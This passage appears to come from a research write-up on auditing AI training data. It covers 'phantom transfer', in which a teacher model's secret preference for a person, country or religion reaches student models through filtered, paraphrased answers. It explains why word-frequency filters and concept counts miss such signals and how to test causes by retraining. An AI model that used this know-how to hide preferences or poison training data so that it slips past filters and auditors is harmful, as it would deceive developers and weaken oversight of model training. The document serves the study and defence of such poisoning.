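SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while a language model that saw examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds never did. SALVE also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from subsets of Tülu 2.5's preference data. The team built these subsets by selecting existing pairs that fit a hidden instruction, a technique from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. SALVE could therefore complement concept counts on ordinary text, though a full mixture with many teachers has no single instruction to recover.

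### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in ordinary instruction data rather than lists of numbers. A teacher model that secretly favoured a person, country or religion wrote short answers to everyday requests, and the team removed the answers that visibly referred to that subject. Student models trained on the rest still came to favour it, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. In most cases the effect also persisted after another model paraphrased every answer.

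The team tested a filter that compares word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, which is close to the method an auditor would use. It flagged about 4% to 5% of the affected examples and roughly the same share of clean ones. It did no better even when the reference was a clean copy of the same dataset.

This transfer may not be strictly subliminal. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post on the work, acknowledges that the text still has associations with the subject. A follow-up, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, tested whether a few obvious examples were responsible and found that they probably were not. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn subtle links between wording and subjects in pretraining, and that many models share these links. If so, phantom transfer is an extreme case of learning from mild examples, with the signal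 spread too thinly for any filter to isolate.

Phantom transfer also weakens one of Google DeepMind's arguments. Different starting weights make the kind of transfer seen with number lists unlikely, but phantom transfer doesn't need shared weights. Something similar to phantom transfer could have carried date confusion from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash.

### Where concept counts can mislead

Suppose a hidden preference makes each of 1,000 concepts 0.3 percentage points more common. Jiang and colleagues' 3-point cut-off would exclude all of them. With 10,000 responses in each dataset, a significance test would usually miss them too if the concepts are common. The student trains on all 1,000 shifts together, but an auditor who ranks concepts one at a time would see nothing unusual.

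A large difference can also lead an auditor to the wrong cause. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compares filtered output from a teacher with an unsafe tendency with filtered output from its base model. Word counts alone separated the two perfectly, and the unsafe teacher's plans were roughly 9 to 14 words long, against 65 for the base model's. But the actions in the teacher's data were on average less consequential than those in the base model's, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious. The paper suggests that there "may be nothing to localize", because training moves the student's weights as a whole towards the teacher's.

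Reading a dataset closely does not reliably reveal its side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers 64 ordinary-looking datasets with known side effects. The researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%, so it would make sense to have one read the data too.

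Even when a count points to the right examples, they may be sufficient to cause a behavior without being necessary for it. An auditor who counted concepts in Gemini's responses might well have singled out the 734 prompts involving dates. Deleting those prompts would have left date confusion almost unchanged, and the auditor could have wrongly concluded that they were unrelated to the confusion.

A better test is to retrain twice, once without the suspected examples and once with their responses replaced by those of a teacher model that doesn't show the behaviour. If only the replacement removes the behaviour, the developer should keep the prompts and use the new responses. If neither change works, the auditor can replace the responses in a whole component of the training mixture, or in all of it, since the cause may be the original teacher rather than any concept in its text.
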